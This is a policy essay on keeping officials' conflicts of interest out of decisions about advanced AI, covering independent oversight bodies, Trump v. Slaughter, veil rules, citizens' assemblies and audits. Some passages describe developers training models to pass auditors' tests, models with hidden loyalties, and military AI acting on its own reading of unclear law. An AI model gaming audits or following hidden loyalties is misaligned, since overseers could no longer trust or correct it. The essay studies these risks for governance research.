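Most of the people who can judge the strongest AI models work for the few companies that build them, or used to. A member of the body who came from one of these companies may own its shares, have friends there and hope to go back. The law could make her sell the shares and bar her from the industry for ten years afterwards, much as California bars its redistricting commissioners from elective office. But most of those commissioners never planned to run for office, whereas an industry ban would shut an AI engineer out of most jobs in her field, so many of the best candidates would refuse the position. Academics would be easier to recruit, though some of them rely on AI companies for money or computing time.

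Whoever funds a body can also capture it. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend 2026) describes a study of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat by Esther Duflo and her coauthors. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors systematically underreported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less. The study doesn't show which change mattered most, but it suggests that honest reporting depends heavily on who hires and pays the auditor.

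An AGI body funded by fining developers would have a different conflict of interest, because it would have a reason to find violations. In *Dr. Bonham's Case* of 1610, the best-known English precedent for *nemo iudex*, London's college of physicians had been punishing unlicensed doctors and apparently kept part of the fines. The Federal Reserve owes a lot of its independence to having its own income. For an AGI body, a fixed levy on all large developers would be a safer source of income than fines, if the body could not raise the levy itself.

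Members would also want to avoid blame. Everyone would know if they approved a model that caused a disaster, but if they blocked one that would have sped up cancer research, the patients it might have saved would never find out. This gives members a reason to be too cautious, whereas an elected official who expects voters to punish her for a pause has a reason to be too lenient. Replacing the official with the body would exchange one bias for another, and it is not obvious which is worse. This is another reason to leave release decisions out of the argument from self-interest.

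Long terms protect members from politicians but keep old opinions in office. Vermeule mentions James Landis, a defender of the New Deal agencies, who complained that judges tended to impose the views of "the day before yesterday". A member who began a fourteen-year term in late 2012, when neural networks had just started to win image-recognition contests, would only now be leaving. A single term of about six years would be a reasonable compromise, with reappointment banned so that members have no need to please whoever would decide on it.

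Capture by companies would matter more for some decisions than for others. A developer could make billions of dollars from a release, but it has much less reason to care whether a government chatbot describes the last election accurately, unless it wants a favor from the president.

### Who chooses the members

State ethics commissions are a useful comparison because they enforce rules on gifts, lobbying and financial disclosure against the politicians who appoint and fund them. Rauh (2015), in *Depending on how they are appointed, State Ethics Commissions can be vulnerable*, counts 41 states that had created one in the previous fifty years. He compared each commission's rules and resources with political reporters' answers to a 2011 Center for Public Integrity survey, which asked whether their state's ethics body was free from political influence.

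Politicians' power over appointments explained more of the variation than anything else Rauh examined. Reporters also thought a commission was freer from interference when its members were harder to remove and when it had more money and staff for each of its tasks, though money mattered more than staff. When the legislature had more say over appointments, a commission seemed less independent if it oversaw the legislature than if it oversaw the governor. Rauh infers that politicians would rather choose friendly commissioners than fire hostile ones or cut their resources.

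The study measures what reporters believed. A reporter who knows that the governor picks the commissioners may assume interference without having seen any. States with honest politicians may also be more willing to adopt strong rules, in which case the study would overstate the effect of the rules. Still, the results fit what Devins and Lewis found about presidents and federal agencies, and Rauh expects them to hold for other bodies that can hurt elected officials directly.

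This is a problem for a federal AGI body because the Constitution has the president nominate senior officers. The president, whom the body most needs to watch, would choose its members, subject only to the Senate's consent. That check works best when the other party controls the Senate. Congress could ask a panel to recommend candidates, as it does for the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, but the president can ignore the list. California's method of screening applicants and drawing names by lot would be hard to reproduce under the Constitution's nomination rule.

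### Auditing, vetoing and operating

The risk from a biased body depends on its powers. If it only audits AI systems and publishes its findings, corrupt members can hide a problem or invent one, but they cannot use the system against anybody. Members with a veto could also block one company to help its rival, or demand a favor in return for approval. A body that operated AGI itself could do much more harm, as the expected-loss example assumed. It could slant a chatbot's answers, search through its critics' messages, or use the system to make itself difficult to abolish. Its members would face the same temptations that justified taking AGI away from politicians, but they would not have to face an election.

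The United States once gave all of these jobs to one insulated body, the Atomic Energy Commission, whose members the president could dismiss only for cause. The commission ran the nuclear weapons program from 1947, and in the 1950s Congress also told it to promote civilian nuclear power and license the reactors. It played down the danger of fallout from its bomb tests in Nevada, and critics complained that it put the industry's growth ahead of safety. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave licensing to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

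AGI could make such a body harder to supervise. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that legislatures can delegate safely only if they can monitor the body they delegate to, judge its performance and take the power back. If an AI far more capable than people held the authority, he argues, several checks that normally work separately would start to fail together, because each requires people who understand what the AI is doing. Rost is writing about an AI that governs, but a human board with exclusive use of such an AI might have much the same advantage. The board could prepare better arguments than the legislators who questioned it and find loopholes in any law meant to restrain it.

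Auditors have to run a model to test it, so keeping auditing separate from operating takes some care. If the auditors had their own copy, they could use it for other things. They could instead work on the developer's computers and log every test, but then the developer might see the tests and train the next model to pass them. One solution is to give the auditors a copy on a machine without an internet connection and let a second office inspect their logs, though this would make it hard to test some dangerous abilities, such as hacking into other systems.

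### Why would officials create it?

Voters created California's and Michigan's redistricting commissions through ballot initiatives, but the United States has no national initiative process. A federal AGI body would need an act of Congress and normally the president's signature, so its creation would depend on the incumbents it was supposed to restrain.

Incumbents might agree to an independent AGI body if they expected to lose power. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg has explained the spread of strong constitutional courts by arguing that a party unsure of winning the next election may want a court to protect it from the other side. Trump cannot be elected president again, and neither party knows who will win in 2028, so Congress could pass limits that take effect in January 2029. The amendment that limited presidents to two terms similarly exempted Harry Truman, who was then in office, and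 a congressional pay raise takes effect only after the next House election. No published proposal seems to apply this idea to AGI.

The same uncertainty can help an independent body survive after its creation. Vermeule describes small tennis tournaments that cannot afford referees, where each player calls the balls that land on her own side. Players have a reason to be honest as long as they want honest calls in return, but they cheat more as the match nears its end. Similarly, parties that expect to take turns in government can accept an independent body that sometimes rules against them. Canada's Parliament could take redistricting back with an ordinary law, but it has kept its independent commissions since 1964. AGI may be a harder case, because a party that thought controlling it would win every later election would have no reason to preserve an independent body for when it was out of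 power.

Officials who create a body can also close it. Andrew Cuomo, then New York's governor, set up the Moreland Commission in 2013 to investigate corruption in state politics and shut it down the next year. *The New York Times* later reported that his office had interfered when the commission looked into groups with ties to him. Cuomo said the commission had done its job, since the legislature had passed new ethics laws.

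### What *Trump v. Slaughter* allows

The standard American answer to this problem used to be protecting officials from dismissal. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an "independent oversight body" license advanced AI, and Wilf-Townsend notes that industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress. He thinks the Supreme Court has now ruled out such protection.

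The case began in March 2025, when Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law let him dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He accused them of none of these and said only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In 1935 the Court had upheld the same law against President Franklin Roosevelt in *Humphrey's Executor*.

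On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so he must be able to fire the officers who use it on his behalf. The Court overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. In the Court's view, an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties, which includes writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in federal court.

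The ruling concerns only the Federal Trade Commission. But dozens of agencies have similar protections, which now appear to be on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Staff may also be vulnerable to dismissal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the Court had made no exception for the rules that protect civil servants from arbitrary dismissal, although other precedents still protect them.

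Roberts also argued that agencies like this were never really independent of politics. Officers whom the president cannot remove tend to become more obedient to Congress, he wrote, and voters no longer know whom to blame. His warning reasonably applies to an AGI body, because members of Congress are incumbents too. But *A President Unbound*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes a warning that agencies could become "mere political instruments" for punishing enemies and rewarding allies. For AGI, presidential control is probably the greater danger, since the president already commands the police, the intelligence agencies and the army, and Congress does not.

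The Court made one exception the same day. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the Court voted 5–4 to uphold her protection from removal. The Court held that the president owed her notice and a chance to answer the allegation, and it left her in office while the case continues. It did not decide whether the allegation, if true, is sufficient cause to remove her.

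The exception relies on history. Congress created two early national banks that influenced the money supply without being fully under the president's control, and the Court saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. Nixon calls even this analogy contested. A precedent from the 1790s would be harder to find for an AGI body.

The table gives the likely legal position of several kinds of federal AGI body. All the entries except those for bodies that write rules or sue are inferences from the two cases and older law, and a court could disagree with them.

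| What the body does | Could Congress stop the president from dismissing its members at will? |
| --- | --- |
| Investigates and reports to Congress | Yes, if it belongs to Congress |
| Writes binding rules for developers or sues them | No |
| Blocks a company's release of a model | Almost certainly not |
| Runs the government's own AI | Probably not |
| Approves AI surveillance of political opponents | Yes, if federal judges do it, because the Constitution protects their tenure |

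Auditing has the best chance of surviving *Slaughter*, and it is also where a biased body could do the least harm. The Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and a commentary in Just Security suggests that Congress consider placing authority outside the executive branch. The GAO is one model. Its head can be removed only through impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress, according to Michael Gilbert, a law professor quoted by the Karsh Institute at the University of Virginia.

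But an auditor that belongs to Congress cannot give orders to the executive branch. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that the head of the GAO could not exercise executive power because Congress could remove him. A similar AGI office could report that the White House had changed America.gov's answers about the 2020 election, but it couldn't order anyone to change them back. The office might not even get the records. When the GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for information about his energy task force, a judge dismissed the case in 2002 for lack of standing, and the GAO did not appeal.

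Congress can still put conditions on how an executive agency acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one member of the minority party. But the president can now fire the members these rules depend on. After Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases for most of the year. If developers needed an AGI body's approval to release a model, no model could be released while the body was empty. If they could go ahead unless the body objected, the president could disable its veto by firing its members.

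Congress could also take back some of the power it has given agencies. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in his concurring opinion that this might require a veto-proof majority, because a president is unlikely to sign a bill that reduces his own authority.

### Governments that regained control

*Slaughter* does not bind other countries, and many parliaments could protect an AGI body by ordinary law. But governments can regain influence over an independent body without openly abolishing it, as the electoral commissions in India and Sri Lanka show.

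India's constitution makes its chief election commissioner as hard to dismiss as a Supreme Court judge, but for decades the government decided who got the job. In March 2023 the Supreme Court gave a role in appointments to a committee of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice, until Parliament passed a law on the subject. That December, Parliament passed a law that replaced the chief justice with a minister chosen by the prime minister, so the government now has two of the three votes and can outvote the opposition leader. This does not prove that later commissioners have favored the government, but Rauh's study suggests that appointments are what a government would most want to control.

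In Sri Lanka, a 2001 amendment gave a cross-party council power over appointments to the election commission and similar bodies. In 2010, President Mahinda Rajapaksa's government passed an amendment that replaced the council with one whose advice he could ignore and removed the two-term limit on presidents. Parliament restored the stronger council in 2015, weakened it in 2020 under Rajapaksa's brother Gotabaya, and restored it again in 2022 after mass protests drove Gotabaya from office.

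Sri Lanka's newly independent election commission still depended on the treasury for money. It called local elections for March 2023, but the treasury withheld the funds and the vote took place more than two years late. The country had defaulted on its debts, so the shortage was real. The supreme court nevertheless ruled in 2024 that President Ranil Wickremesinghe, who was also the finance minister, had violated citizens' rights by failing to provide the money.

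These two cases don't show how often such reversals happen, but in both the government kept the commission and used appointments or money to gain influence over it. An AGI body would be especially easy to weaken by cutting its funding, because its computers and engineers would cost far more than a boundary commission's maps.

### Who holds the computers?

An AGI body could have members with secure tenure, a good budget and a clear legal power to say no, and still be unable to enforce its decisions. The United States Institute of Peace, a nonprofit corporation that Congress created, could not stop the administration from taking it over in March 2025. The administration had fired most of the institute's board, and its leaders argued that the dismissals were illegal. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency then entered the headquarters with help from the Washington police. A federal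 judge ruled in May that the takeover was unlawful, but by then the administration had dismissed most of the staff and transferred the building to another agency. An appeals court soon suspended the ruling.

The president has less physical control over AI than over federal buildings, because the strongest models run mostly in data centers that private companies own. To use a model against the body's orders, he would need a company to cooperate or a way to compel it. A disagreement between the president, the company and the body would at least give courts and reporters time to notice. If the government moved AGI development onto its own machines, that protection would disappear, and the body would have to rely on officials who answer to the president.

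The Atomic Energy Commission once had physical control of the country's atomic bombs, a kind of control that an AGI body would lack. It took custody of the bombs in 1947, and President Truman turned down the military's request for them the following year. But the law let the president order the commission to hand weapons over. Truman transferred some during the Korean War, and by the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. The military had a good reason to want custody, since it could not respond quickly to an attack with bombs that another agency kept, and generals could make the same argument about AGI.

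Engineers could encrypt a model so that nobody can start it without keys from both the government and the AGI body. Encryption would offer less protection once the model was running, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever has the machine can try to copy them. Chipmakers sell processors that are meant to prevent this, but in 2025 researchers broke the protection on several of them with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacks required physical access to the machine, which the government would have.

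The executive also commands the soldiers, and a body's legal independence may not keep them out. South Korea's constitution makes its National Election Commission independent, but on the night President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the commission's offices as well as to parliament. The troops entered the offices, photographed the commission's servers, and left only when his attempt to impose martial law was collapsing. Yoon later said he wanted to check whether the system was vulnerable to hacking. The commission's legal status did matter four months later, when the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office and counted the raid among his violations of the constitution.

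Legal independence can therefore constrain even a president with an army, as long as enough people still treat the law as binding. In Seoul, those people included lawmakers who climbed fences to reach the chamber and soldiers who were slow to carry out orders. If obedient AI replaced the soldiers, as Forethought fears, a court could still rule for the independent body, but the ruling might have no effect.

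## Which measures short of full insulation would address the conflict?

A legislature can leave a decision with elected officials and still reduce what they gain from deciding selfishly. American reformers have needed such measures more since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because Congress can no longer protect most regulators from dismissal. The older measures come from work on elections, companies and constitutions, so applying them to AGI is an inference. The safeguards designed for AI come mainly from Forethought.

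### Rules that hide who will benefit

An official who regulates the stock market may have to put her investments in a blind trust. She still wants to make money, but she no longer knows which decisions would help her. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, calls this a veil rule, meaning a rule that restrains self-interest by making officials uncertain who will gain from a decision. The name comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they would be in the resulting society. Real officials know who they are, so most veil rules instead hide who will gain or lose from a decision.

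One way to address the conflict of interest is to delay the decision's effect. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next House election. A member who expects to lose her seat would otherwise be especially keen on an immediate raise, but the delay gives her little reason to vote for a raise, because the money may go to the rival who beats her.

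Congress could use the same delay for political content rules. Suppose it lets the president decide which AI models are too biased for the government to buy. In this invented example, the president's party gains 5 points a year from this power and the other party loses 5. The power lasts six years, and the next presidential election is two years away.

| Ruling party's chance of winning the election | Expected gain if the rule starts now | Expected gain if it starts after the election |
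| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 percent | −2 | −12 |
| 50 percent | 10 | 0 |
| 80 percent | 22 | 12 |

In a close race, the delay removes all of the ruling party's expected gain. A party that is confident of winning still expects to gain a lot, and it might be confident because it controls AI that can help it win.

A legislature can also keep its members from knowing who will benefit from a rule by writing rules that are general and apply only to the future. Vermeule shows why a rule needs both features. A law that punishes "anyone named Vermeule" who steals from now on applies only to the future, but everyone knows its target. If a law instead punishes everyone who has stolen in the past, it is general, but legislators know whether it would punish their friends. For America.gov, Congress could require the chatbot to report the certified result of every federal election and the outcome of every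 impeachment, whoever is president. If the rule covered only the 2020 election, legislators would know who benefits.

Some lawyers hope officials will be fair if they know a decision will last, since opponents may later use it against them. Vermeule doubts this, because officials care more about the next election than about distant ones and expect their opponents to reinterpret any inconvenient precedent. Judges can also write a decision so narrowly that it sets no precedent. In *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, the Supreme Court limited its reasoning to "the present circumstances".

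The Constitution's veil rules mostly restrain Congress, but the president's appointees make most AGI decisions. Vermeule attributes the focus on Congress to the framers' belief that legislatures did too much and presidents might do too little. Veil rules could worsen presidential inaction, because an official with nothing to gain from acting may not act. Congress can still restrain the executive by statute, and Vermeule reads the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, as partly such a restraint.

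Delay also makes decisions less informed. Vermeule imagines a ten-year delay on all legislation, which would leave a country with laws written by people who knew nothing of its current problems. For AI, even two years may be too long, because a rule on releasing dangerous models would take effect after companies had replaced the models it was written for.

### Consent of the opposition

New Zealand's electoral law protects a few of its provisions, including the voting age and the length of Parliament's term. Changing them requires the votes of three-quarters of all members of Parliament or a majority in a referendum. The governing party therefore normally needs votes from its opponents, who have good reason to check whether a change would favor the governing party. The clause that sets the three-quarters requirement is not itself protected, so a simple majority could repeal it, but no government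 has done so since Parliament adopted the arrangement in 1956.

Requiring the opposition's consent would be most valuable for surveillance of political opponents, but American law makes this difficult. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot override an executive decision except by passing a law, so a statute could not let the minority leader veto a surveillance request. A statute could instead require a judge's approval and prompt notice to the leaders of both parties whenever an agency used AI tools on a candidate or party official. The president already has to report covert actions to members of Congress from both parties.

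British surveillance law shows that a safeguard can involve the wrong politician. Before an intelligence agency intercepts the communications of a member of Parliament, it ordinarily needs approval from a minister, a judge and the prime minister. The prime minister's approval is meant to be an extra protection, but the prime minister has a strong interest in knowing the opposition's plans, and the leader of the opposition has no role in the process.

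Requiring both parties' consent also fails when they have the same interest, as in California in 2001, when both wanted safe seats. When their interests differ, they may deadlock. The Federal Election Commission has six seats, no more than three of which can go to one party, and needs four votes to act, so it has often split evenly over whether to pursue a complaint. Whether deadlock is harmful depends on what happens without agreement. A candidate keeps her privacy if the parties cannot agree to spy on her, but AI development continues if they cannot agree on a pause.

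Even notice has risks. If a party leader learns that the police suspect one of her staff of working for a foreign state, she might warn him, so a judge would need the power to delay the notice in such cases. The government would then ask for a delay whenever it could.

### Stricter review by courts

Courts could strictly review any decision in which an official has a conflict of interest, unless a neutral body has approved it. Rave (2018), in *Institutional Competence in Fiduciary Government*, argues that this would spare judges from making many political judgments, because they could defer to the neutral body, as they already do in business cases.

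Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, developed a well-known version of this. A controlling shareholder who bought out the others traditionally had to prove in court that both the price and the process were fair. If he agreed from the start to require approval from independent directors and from a majority of the other shareholders, the court would usually let the deal stand. The law did not require him to seek these approvals, but a lawsuit was much riskier for him without them.

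For district maps, the remedy now depends mainly on state courts, because federal courts no longer hear claims of partisan gerrymandering.

Among AGI decisions, chip export licenses are the most promising candidates for strict judicial review. Congress could require it for any license decision made by an official whose family owned shares in an affected company, unless officials with no such interest had approved the decision. A financial stake is easy to define, and the Commerce Department has plenty of staff without one. Congress would first have to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts these decisions from the usual form of judicial review.

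The remedy would do less for a government chatbot. All the president's appointees have some interest in what it says about him, so none of them could give disinterested approval. It is also unclear who could sue. A citizen who gets an evasive answer about the 2020 election has probably not suffered the kind of injury that federal courts require, and the First Amendment does not oblige the government to be neutral in its own speech. Congress could create a right to accurate information, but a court would still need a way to judge whether an answer was fair. It can compare a company's price with the prices of similar companies, but it has no market price to use as a benchmark for a description of the president.

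Courts are also slow. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's newest models ended within weeks, before most lawsuits would have got past their opening stages.

### Commissions that can only propose

An independent commission with the power to make law can do a lot of harm if a party captures it. Elmendorf (2005), in *Representation Reinforcement Through Advisory Commissions*, proposes a permanent commission that could only investigate problems with election law and draft bills to fix them. The legislature would have to vote on each bill without amending it, or the bill would go to a referendum.

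The compulsory vote matters because legislators can usually kill a reform quietly, by never scheduling it or amending it until it does nothing. A recorded yes or no gives a challenger something to campaign on. Elmendorf points to the 2004 presidential election, in which John Kerry presented himself as the true supporter of the 9/11 Commission's proposals and George W. Bush as equivocal. Legislators will be afraid to reject a commission's bills if voters trust it. If a party captures the commission and this becomes known, voters can ignore it, and it loses its influence without anyone having to abolish it.

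Iowa uses this method for its district maps. Nonpartisan legislative staff draw a map, and both chambers vote on it without amendments, apart from corrections. If they reject it, they vote on a second map in the same way. Only the third can be amended like an ordinary bill. When Elmendorf wrote, the legislature had never rejected a final proposal. In 2021 the state senate rejected the first map, but the legislature adopted the second.

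Elmendorf's other examples are less reassuring. Legislatures in Canadian provinces have seldom openly rejected a commission's map, but some have changed the law governing the commission at the last moment, so that an unwelcome map never took effect. Anticorruption commissions in the Australian states of New South Wales and Queensland investigated powerful officials and forced some to resign. Queensland's legislature responded by removing its commission's right to go to the state's supreme court and giving a parliamentary committee substantial control over its daily work. In New South Wales, hostile politicians cut the commission's budget and jurisdiction. According to Australian observers Elmendorf cites, politicians did not dare to abolish either commission, but they were able to weaken both without doing so.

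Utah is stronger evidence against the idea, because its legislature openly ignored its advisory commission's maps and the majority party kept control. Iowa's results may differ partly because its procedure forces a vote on the staff's own map. Iowa also has an unusually long tradition of nonpartisan redistricting, so the procedure may not work as well elsewhere.

A commission of this kind could draft the neutrality standard for AI models that the federal government buys. It would exercise no executive power, so Congress could probably protect its members from dismissal by the president even after *Slaughter*. But a majority of either chamber can change that chamber's rules to cancel the promised vote, and the president can veto the bill. The commission would also work only if voters cared, but Elmendorf concedes that strong partisans may side with a biased representative, and few people will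 follow a bill about government purchasing.

Congress has used a more forceful version to close military bases, which members tend to defend in their own districts. A commission proposed a list of closures, the president accepted or rejected all of it, and an accepted list took effect unless Congress voted down all of it. Over five rounds between 1988 and 2005, this process closed more than 350 installations, and Congress never rejected a list. Congress could use the same procedure to choose sites for public supercomputers, which members would also want in their own districts. It would not suit chip licenses, because companies request them one at a time throughout the year.

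### Citizens' assemblies and direct votes

In 1996 British Columbia's New Democrats won a majority of seats with fewer votes than the Liberals. The Liberal leader, Gordon Campbell, promised to let citizens review the electoral system, and he kept the promise after the same system gave his party 77 of 79 seats in 2001.

The Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform met in 2004. Officials sent letters to randomly selected voters, invited those who were interested to meetings, and drew names by lot there. They chose one man and one woman from each of the 79 districts and added two Indigenous members, for a total of 160 plus an appointed chair. Sitting politicians could not serve. Fewer than one in ten people who received a letter expressed interest, so the members were probably more civic-minded than the average voter.

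The members of British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform spent several weekends studying electoral systems, held about fifty public hearings, and deliberated in the autumn of 2004. By 146 votes to 7, they recommended the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates in districts that elect several members. In a referendum in May 2005, the proposal won 57.7 percent of the vote and a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, but it failed because the government had set a threshold of 60 percent. At a second referendum in 2009, only 39 percent supported it.

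The assembly chose the proposal, but politicians still decided what the assembly could discuss and how many votes its proposal needed. There are good reasons to require more than a bare majority for a new electoral system, but a party that has done well under the old system also has a selfish reason to require it.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson has defended giving citizens this role. In *Just Elections* (2002), as Elmendorf notes, he holds that no democratic institution should have the final say over the rules of its own membership. In a later essay on the British Columbia assembly, *Who Should Govern Who Governs?* (2008), he argues that citizens should have ultimate authority over the electoral system. His principle about membership is narrower than *nemo iudex* because it covers only rules about who holds office. It could support letting citizens set the rule on what a government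 chatbot says about elections, but it does not cover a pause in AI development.

Kang, in *De-Rigging Elections*, also wants voters to decide, but he would leave the drafting to legislators. He argues that a district map is a choice among values such as competition, minority representation and stable communities, so handing that choice to insulated experts is "offensive to a democracy". Each legislator would vote for one map, and the two maps with the most votes would go to a statewide ballot. Each party would have to moderate its map, because a heavily partisan one would lose to its rival's. The vote would be automatic, so nobody would have to run an expensive signature drive to challenge a gerrymander.

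Kang has some historical support. Between 1918 and 1962, before the Supreme Court required districts of equal population, voters in eight states used ballot measures at least ten times to redistribute legislative seats. But he also blames the defeat of a 2005 California proposal, which would have given redistricting to three retired judges, on voters' dislike of unaccountable experts. That explanation looks weaker now, because the proposal's sponsor, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, had become unpopular, and three years later California voters approved a citizens' commission that was just as insulated.

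The voting rule in his plan is also flawed, because a party with more than two-thirds of the seats can divide its votes and put both maps on the ballot. California's Democrats had 60 of the 80 Assembly seats in 2025, so they could have given each of two maps 30 votes and beaten anything the 20 Republicans supported. Even with a fair choice of maps, the majority party's voters could outvote the minority party's, as they did on Proposition 50.

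Kang's distinction between election administration and redistricting is useful for AGI. He accepts nonpartisan control of election administration because people broadly agree that officials should count votes accurately and treat voters alike. For similar reasons, experts could oversee a chatbot's answers about who won an election. Deciding what makes a model politically neutral, or how much risk justifies a pause, is much more like drawing a district map.

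An assembly of randomly chosen Americans could recommend a level of risk at which AI development should pause, and Congress could vote on the recommendation. The United States has no national referendum, so the public could not decide directly. The British Columbia assembly took most of a year, so an assembly on AI would have to finish well before any emergency. Its members would also depend on technical advice from people with strong interests in the answer. Whoever chose these advisers would have a lot of influence, so neither the White House nor the AI companies should choose them.

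### Published rules for government AI

Forethought adds two conditions to its rule against partisan use of government AI: people should always be able to read the instructions of an AI they talk to, and those instructions should not direct it to influence them without their knowledge. For America.gov, the government could publish the chatbot's system prompt, its filters and a dated record of every change, with the name of the office that approved it. This would make interference easier to detect, though the president would still have a stake in the answers. With these records, reporters could have checked within minutes whether someone had added a filter for the 2020 election during the launch.

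Experience with Grok suggests that publishing system prompts can help outsiders look for the cause of a model's behavior, but may not prevent that behavior or fully explain it. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the "white genocide" incident in May 2025. Two months later, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. People who read the published prompts soon found a new line that encouraged politically incorrect claims. xAI removed the line, but later blamed other instructions in outdated code. A government could also change a model's answers by retraining it, without changing the published prompt.

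Police could publish which surveillance tools they own, which approvals they need to use them, and how many times they have used them on political figures. They cannot publish everything about the tools, because suspects would learn how to avoid them.

### Access for Congress and both parties

An official with sole access to the strongest AI could plan campaigns, find loopholes in the law and predict opponents' moves better than anyone else. Forethought therefore recommends sharing the AI's strategic abilities with the public where possible. At a minimum, the executive and the legislature, including members of several parties, should get the same access as the head of state. Where sharing an ability is too dangerous, as with weapons research, several government bodies should oversee its use and review the logs.

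Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, after a fight with President Nixon over spending, partly so that it would not have to rely on the president's figures. It could correct a similar imbalance in AI by requiring that, when a developer gives the executive early access to a model under Executive Order 14409, an office serving both parties in Congress receive the model at the same time and with similar computing power. The model would be much less useful to the opposition if it could run only one copy while the White House could run a million.

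Sharing access makes leaks more likely, which matters most for models that can find flaws in computer systems. Forethought proposes giving those abilities first to people who protect critical systems, and monitoring how they are used. The opposition also needs a legal right to access. Since 1952, presidents have usually offered intelligence briefings to the other party's nominee, but this is only a custom, and a president who feared losing could end it. Equal access would not help new parties, and the two established parties might prefer to keep them excluded.

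### Several suppliers, and AI that refuses unlawful orders

If one company supplies all of an army's AI, anyone who secretly tampers with that company's models could control the whole army. Forethought recommends that militaries buy from several suppliers whose products rely on AI from different developers. If the suppliers all used the same developer, an army could buy drones from five of them and still have every drone running on the same compromised model.

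Buying AI from several companies protects better against a treacherous supplier than against the official who does the buying. America.gov already uses models from two companies, and the same office can give both the same instructions. Competition may even strengthen an official who wants fewer restrictions, because he can turn to a less demanding supplier. Forethought also recommends contracts that limit how governments use AI, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how hard it may be for a company to insist on such limits alone.

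A system that refuses unlawful orders would restrain the buyer more directly. For instance, an AI surveillance tool could refuse to search a candidate's messages unless a judge's approval was on file. The government could hardly repeat its objection to Anthropic, because it asked for "all lawful uses" and this tool would permit them all. But that means the tool would also permit any self-serving search that the law does not prohibit.

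Military systems would face harder questions. An order to drag lawmakers out of parliament, like the one a commander described in Seoul, is a relatively easy case. An order to surround the building might be an attempted coup or a response to a bomb threat, and the AI would have to decide before any court could. Forethought considers three ways to handle unclear law, and finds problems with all of them:

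- The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but that would give the writers too much power, since nobody else might know what they intended.
- It could obey a committee, but the committee might then use the AI to seize power.
- It could rely on its own reading, but it might act on a loophole that nobody had anticipated.

Forethought's most confident advice is to test the systems on a very wide range of unusual cases before deployment. It also suggests requiring orders from several people to use large groups of autonomous weapons, and tentatively proposes that such weapons never fire on citizens at home. These precautions would make a coup harder even if the AI misjudged the law. They would also slow an army down, and commanders may resist them for that reason alone.

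Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. It hopes that some will survive because no one person can remove them, and that others will be hard to remove if they are already established and do little harm to productivity. It also argues from the veil of ignorance that powerful people who do not yet know which of them might control the strongest AI all have reason to support protections now. That reason will weaken as soon as one of them takes the lead.

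### Outside audits

An auditor could test whether a model treats politicians alike, obeys the law or has a hidden loyalty. The last test would require the most access. Forethought proposes giving auditors the model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code that produced it, because someone who only talks to a model may see nothing wrong.

Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 that provide for outside audits of AI. One advantage of state laws is that the president does not appoint the officials who enforce them. But a state cannot order a federal agency to open its systems to inspection, so auditors might find a bias in the model a company sells but miss an instruction the White House added later. Congress could also override the state laws.

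Catching that instruction would require an audit of the government's own version of the model. A congressional audit office could question America.gov as any member of the public can, but it would need the executive's cooperation to see the system prompt or the logs. For release decisions, voters and Congress can learn from audits what a model can do, but not whether the risk is worth taking.

### Which measure suits which decision?

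The pairings in the table are judgments, and several decisions would need more than one measure.

| AGI decision | Best-suited measures | How they would reduce the conflict | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public communication | A general rule on facts about elections and officeholders, with published instructions and outside testing | The same rule would bind every president, and outsiders could see changes | Answers can be true but one-sided |
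| Domestic surveillance | A judge's approval, notice to both parties' leaders, and tools that refuse unapproved searches | Officials could not secretly target opponents on their own authority | The law may permit too much, and notice may come late |
| Political content rules | An advisory commission's bill, put to a vote without amendments and delayed until after a presidential election | The ruling party would not know who would benefit | A party sure of winning still gains, and Congress can cancel the vote |
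| Release | Outside audits with published results | Officials could not easily hide or exaggerate a danger | Somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept |
| Access | Equal access for Congress and both major parties | No official would have the strongest AI to himself | Leaks, unequal computing power and the exclusion of new parties |
| Computing power | All-or-nothing lists for public sites, and strict court review of licenses when an official has a financial stake | Members could not trade favors site by site, and conflicted officials would have a reason to seek neutral approval | Courts are slow, and Congress would have to let them review licenses |
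| A pause | A citizens' assembly that recommends a risk threshold in advance, followed by a vote in Congress | People with no office to lose would propose the threshold | It takes about a year, and Congress can ignore it |
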